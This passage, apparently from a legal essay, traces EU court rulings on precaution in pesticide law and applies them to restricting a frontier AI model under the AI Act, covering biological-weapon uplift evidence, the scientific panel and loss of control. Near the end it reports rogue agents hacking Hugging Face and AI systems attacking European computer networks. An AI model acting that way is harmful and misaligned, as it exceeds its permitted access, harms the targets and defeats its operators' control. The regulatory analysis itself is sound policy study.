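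In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions, but the General Court upheld them in 2018. It required the Commission to show that the substances no longer met the conditions for approval, and found that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had supplied enough evidence of risk. Bayer lost its appeal in 2021. A challenge to lax national exemptions succeeded in 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled that member states could not use emergency permits to allow neonicotinoid-treated seeds that EU law had expressly banned.

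But on the same day in 2018, a manufacturer won on the cost-benefit point that Pfizer had lost. The General Court largely annulled similar restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. The Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle calls for such an assessment, and by 2013, unlike in Pfizer's case, it bound the Commission.

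In *Blaise* (2019), French activists on trial for damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller challenged the EU's pesticide law itself. They argued that its rules were too lax, partly because manufacturers supply the safety studies. The Court of Justice reviewed the legislation only for manifest error and found none, but it held that authorities must not give a manufacturer's studies more weight than the most reliable and recent independent science.

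Environmental groups did better in 2025. EU approval of a pesticide's active substance normally lasts up to ten years, and the Commission can extend it temporarily while a renewal is pending. In three judgments of 19 November, the General Court held that such extensions may not be automatic or systematic, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2025). One of the judgments, *PAN Europe v Commission* (2025), concerned the fungicide dimoxystrobin. The winning applicant, the campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, reported in *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend pesticide approvals* that the Commission had extended the fungicide's approval by six years without properly justifying the time needed to finish the risk assessment.

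The other major case concerned cypermethrin, an insecticide that the Commission had reapproved with measures to reduce its risks to bees and aquatic life. PAN Europe argued that this breached the precautionary principle. The General Court rejected its challenge in 2024, as EU Law Live reported in *General Court upholds approval renewal of cypermethrin despite identified risks*. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside on 18 December 2025, according to PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026), a letter to the Commission.

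| Case | How a party used precaution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*, 2003 | To defend a national suspension | Left to the Italian court |
| Paraquat, 2007 | To attack an approval | Succeeded |
| Neonicotinoids, 2018 and 2021 | To defend EU restrictions | Succeeded |
| Fipronil, 2018 | To defend EU restrictions | Largely failed |
| *Blaise*, 2019 | To attack EU legislation | Failed |
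| Neonicotinoid-treated seeds, 2023 | To attack national exemptions | Succeeded |
| Dimoxystrobin, 2025 | To attack a long extension | Succeeded |
| Cypermethrin, 2025 | To attack a renewal | Succeeded on appeal |

The fipronil, paraquat and dimoxystrobin cases support the view that procedural duties have real force, because the Commission lost each one at least partly over something it had failed to examine or justify. They also give the critics some support, since none of these courts annulled an EU restriction because the evidence of risk was too weak. A procedural defeat may also change little in practice. PAN Europe's cypermethrin case formally challenged the Commission's refusal to review the renewal, so winning it did not take the insecticide off the market. The Commission issued its new decision in July 2026, and PAN Europe's *Press releases* (2026) complained that it had still not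 banned cypermethrin.

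## What the judgment implies for restricting frontier AI

The pesticide cases, like *Pfizer*, concerned chemicals that might harm health or the environment. Frontier AI models come under the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI in the EU's internal market. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. The judgment is relevant to restricting such a model only if the precautionary principle applies to the Act.

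### Does the principle cover AI?

The articles that let the Commission restrict a model do not mention precaution, but the Act's definition of systemic risk leaves room for it because it can cover harm that has never happened before. The definition, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* page, includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society, such as harm to people's health, security and fundamental rights.

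The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more explicit. Providers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Two recitals in its Safety and Security chapter refer to proportionality and the precautionary principle, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Recitals explain a text's purpose and create no duties, so these two could help a court interpret the Code but could not justify a restriction by themselves.

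*Pfizer* gives a better reason to extend the precautionary principle, since the judges had already applied it beyond environmental law, in agricultural policy, to protect health. The AI Act also aims at a high level of protection for health and safety. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, human life is at stake and the uncertainty is about facts, as it was with virginiamycin. It would be strange to apply the principle to resistant bacteria from pig feed but not to the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

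The case is weaker for some of the AI Act's other aims. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace the precautionary principle to environmental, health and safety law, where it justified preventive measures when the science was uncertain. The Act also protects rights such as dignity, free expression and a fair trial, and they note an argument that measuring the value of a right is inherently contradictory. If risk in the Act mainly means a threat to constitutional values, precaution is less useful. Researchers can establish whether a hiring system rejects applicants from one ethnic group, but a court cannot learn from further study whether the law should tolerate it.

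Gasiola and colleagues think that rights and risk measurement are compatible. They read the Act as weighing a system's potential harm to rights against the purpose it serves, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. They favour putting severity first. But they find that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines. The legislators set the Act's risk levels for AI systems from the top down, based on an abstract assessment, which is a fair reason to doubt how closely those levels match real risk. An order against a single model could not rest on an abstract assessment, because *Pfizer* requires evidence of the risk the authority is acting on.

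### How writers on AI use precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the most ambitious case for precaution in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life oblige states under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree on the probability, but say it is "generally agreed that the risk is non-zero". Their evidence includes a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

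This argument would not justify taking a product off the EU market. Every product has a non-zero risk, and the judges in *Pfizer* did not exempt the gravest harms from their evidence test. A survey shows that informed people take a danger seriously, but not how a particular model would cause it. But Druzin and colleagues argue for something broader, a duty to regulate, whereas *Pfizer* concerns when an authority may act. States could meet much of that duty by requiring tests, monitoring and incident reports, which burden a company far less than a ban and so need less evidence to be proportionate.

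Mougan and colleagues ask how much testing a regulator may demand. Some of them work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but they write in a personal capacity. They would start with cheap tests, since a model that clearly fails simple questions is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If the model passes or the result is unclear, evaluators move on to more realistic and expensive tests. Their worked example compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The cheapest directs the model to the faulty code, so failing it is reassuring, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger.

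For Mougan and colleagues, precaution is a reason to continue testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. The judges in *Pfizer* used it for nearly the opposite purpose, to let the institutions act before completing their assessment. The two uses are compatible as long as testing is not a condition for every restriction. If it were, the Commission would be back in SCAN's position, waiting for numbers that might take years to produce.

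These works also rely on different legal authorities. Mougan and colleagues call precaution a binding principle of EU law, but they cite the Commission's 2000 Communication for this. They cite judgments other than *Pfizer* on the regulator's discretion. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Alpharma*. The choice of authority matters because *Alpharma* let the institutions act with very little evidence about the product itself, whereas under the Communication the Commission should compare the consequences of acting and not acting. The fipronil ruling shows that a court will enforce that comparison.

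The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the Commission's science and ethics advisers dated 16 November 2026, comes close to precaution in its abstract without naming it. The statement favours letting low-risk applications advance faster, but with stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Irreversibility also counted heavily in *Pfizer*. But the statement calls for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", and its abstract gives no test for how much evidence would justify a ban.

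### A model that might help make biological weapons

If the Commission wanted to take a frontier model off the EU market because the model may help people make biological weapons, it would use its powers under Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), but the Commission's online edition marks no changes to Articles 92 and 93.

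The Commission would start by collecting evidence. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documents and risk assessments, and JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that a provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then test the model to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

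Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine, so a court would probably let it challenge the request like any other binding decision. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is much harsher. The principle of proportionality would probably close this gap, because a court would struggle to see how a withdrawal could be necessary on weaker evidence than a safeguard requires.

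A provider might also argue that the Commission can use these powers only against companies that break the rules. Recital 164 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes restriction and withdrawal as ways to enforce compliance with providers' obligations. A company that had followed the Code and done every required test could say there was nothing left to enforce. The Commission's best answer is that providers of these models must also mitigate systemic risks, and that if a model still gives real help with a weapon, the mitigation has failed.

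### The scientific panel's role

The closest equivalent to SCAN is the scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel needs far less than proof, but it cannot rely on conjecture because the risk must be concrete. An alert can therefore start an investigation, but the Commission would need more to justify withdrawing a model.

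The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets rules for the panel that largely match what the judges expected of scientific advice. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel publishes its opinions, except for trade secrets and other sensitive material. A majority of members must vote for an alert, and the AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. If the Office decides to act, a rapporteur and two other members advise the Commission on the measures.

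Access to evidence is a weaker point. When the panel wants a provider's confidential documents, a third of its members must support the request, the AI Office must approve it, and only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents. Most members may therefore have to vote on an alert without reading the most important evidence. A court could still accept the alert, but the Commission would need to show how the panel reached its view.

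The Act does not oblige the Commission to wait for an alert, but bypassing the panel would be unwise. *Alpharma* allowed the institutions to act without their committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances, and a court would ask why the Commission had ignored the 60 experts it had appointed to advise on such questions. If the panel advised against a restriction, the Commission could overrule it only by giving reasons of the same scientific level.

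### Weighing conflicting evidence

The provider would point to a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The Commission would point to the later *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), in which the developer, Anthropic, treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for non-novel weapons.

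The trial deserves weight because it tested whether novices can turn a model's knowledge into practical skill, which high scores on written biology tests cannot establish. In *Pfizer*, neither side had such a direct experiment on people. But the novices used models more than a year older than Claude Opus 5.5. A result that is not statistically significant also does not prove that there was no effect, and a trial of 153 people can miss a modest one. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

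Anthropic's decision is more recent but harder to interpret. A developer may treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule the danger out. If the Commission cited that decision as proof of danger, it would be using one precaution as evidence for another. The Commission would need the test results behind the decision and enough expertise to judge them, because the judges in *Pfizer* insisted that an authority understand the scientific question for itself.

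The two pieces of evidence are therefore compatible. Older models may have given beginners little practical help while a newer one gives more, or the newer one may only be better at written tests. The Commission could learn more by testing the model it wants to restrict. It would also have to consider every step from a model's answer to an attack, including whether someone has the intention, materials and skill, and a way to use the result. As with virginiamycin, the full sequence may be very unlikely even if each step is possible. But the Commission would not need an exact figure, and it could reasonably accept only a much lower probability of an epidemic than of a failed hospital treatment.

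The Commission would probably lose if it relied only on Anthropic's decision, because it would have no scientific assessment of its own. It would have a good chance of winning if its own tests found that the model gave substantial help, the panel agreed, and the Commission explained why the trial did not settle the matter for a newer model. It would not have to show that a novice had made a weapon, since requiring that would repeat Pfizer's mistake of demanding evidence of a first infected patient.

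The provider would then argue proportionality, and its case would be stronger than Pfizer's. It could offer to block dangerous answers more reliably, to give advanced biology features only to vetted researchers, or to monitor for misuse. Article 93 allows the Commission to make such commitments binding after a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The judges rejected Pfizer's alternatives partly because resistance might never fade, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change its safeguards quickly, and the Commission can test whether they work. The Commission could defend a withdrawal more easily after these measures had failed.

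Once a provider has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, users can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and no recall will retrieve every copy. This is the closest AI equivalent of irreversible antibiotic resistance. It is a strong reason to act before publication, and it makes a late ban less useful.

The provider would also have a procedural advantage. Unlike the ban on virginiamycin, a restriction on one model would be an individual decision. Recital 164 also gives providers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law, which normally include a hearing before the authority acts.

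### Where the comparison is weaker

Virginiamycin was the same substance for over thirty years, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Few people may still use a model by the time a careful trial of it is published. The evidence test is still workable, because the court judges a measure on the evidence available when the authority acted, and the Commission can set an early date for review. The Commission could also draw on evidence about similar models, as the institutions did with related antibiotics in *Alpharma*. If a very similar model is dangerous, that is ordinary evidence that the model in question is too, but restricting a model because its successor may be worse is much closer to conjecture.

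Developers also hold much of the evidence. In *Pfizer*, both sides could argue over published studies, but the most informative tests of a frontier model may exist only inside the company that built it. The Commission's powers to demand documents and access largely address this problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that in November 2026 the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, politicians and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and say that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

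Secrecy could also make a restriction harder to defend in court. The Commission must give reasons that the provider can answer and judges can review, but publishing the details of a biological danger might help someone cause the harm. Confidential annexes can solve part of this problem. Developers may also disclose less if every candid warning becomes the basis for a ban. The Commission would reduce that risk if it treated a disclosure as a reason to investigate rather than as sufficient grounds for a ban.

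The shortage of incident data is a bigger obstacle for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, than for biological weapons. That shortage has eased, however. Uuk's newsletter describes a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents, and the open letter refers to AI systems that attacked European computer systems in 2026. Incidents like these mean that some loss-of-control risks are no longer purely hypothetical.

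Incidents in which autonomous operation went wrong are still far from evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Like the live-rat study, they make one step in a longer chain more plausible. The Commission could use them to justify limits on that kind of operation, such as closer monitoring or restricted network access. It would need scientific support for the later steps as well to withdraw a model because it might one day escape all human control. Waiting for a catastrophe to supply that support would defeat the purpose of precaution, so much of it would have to come from controlled experiments.

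Withdrawing a general-purpose model can harm health and safety as well as profits, because the model may help doctors, vaccine researchers and people defending computer networks. This problem hardly arose with virginiamycin, since farmers could raise animals without the drug and the judges could place public health above money. The Commission would have to weigh the losses to health, safety and profits before restricting a model. A narrow restriction on dangerous uses would preserve most of the benefits.

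If several rival models give the same help, removing one from the market may only send users to another. *Pfizer* gives the Commission some support against this objection, because the court allowed the Council to begin with European farms while meat imports continued. But those imports were a very small share of the market. If equally capable models remained easy to obtain, the Commission would have to explain what the restriction achieved, and it might do better to set the same safeguard for all of them.
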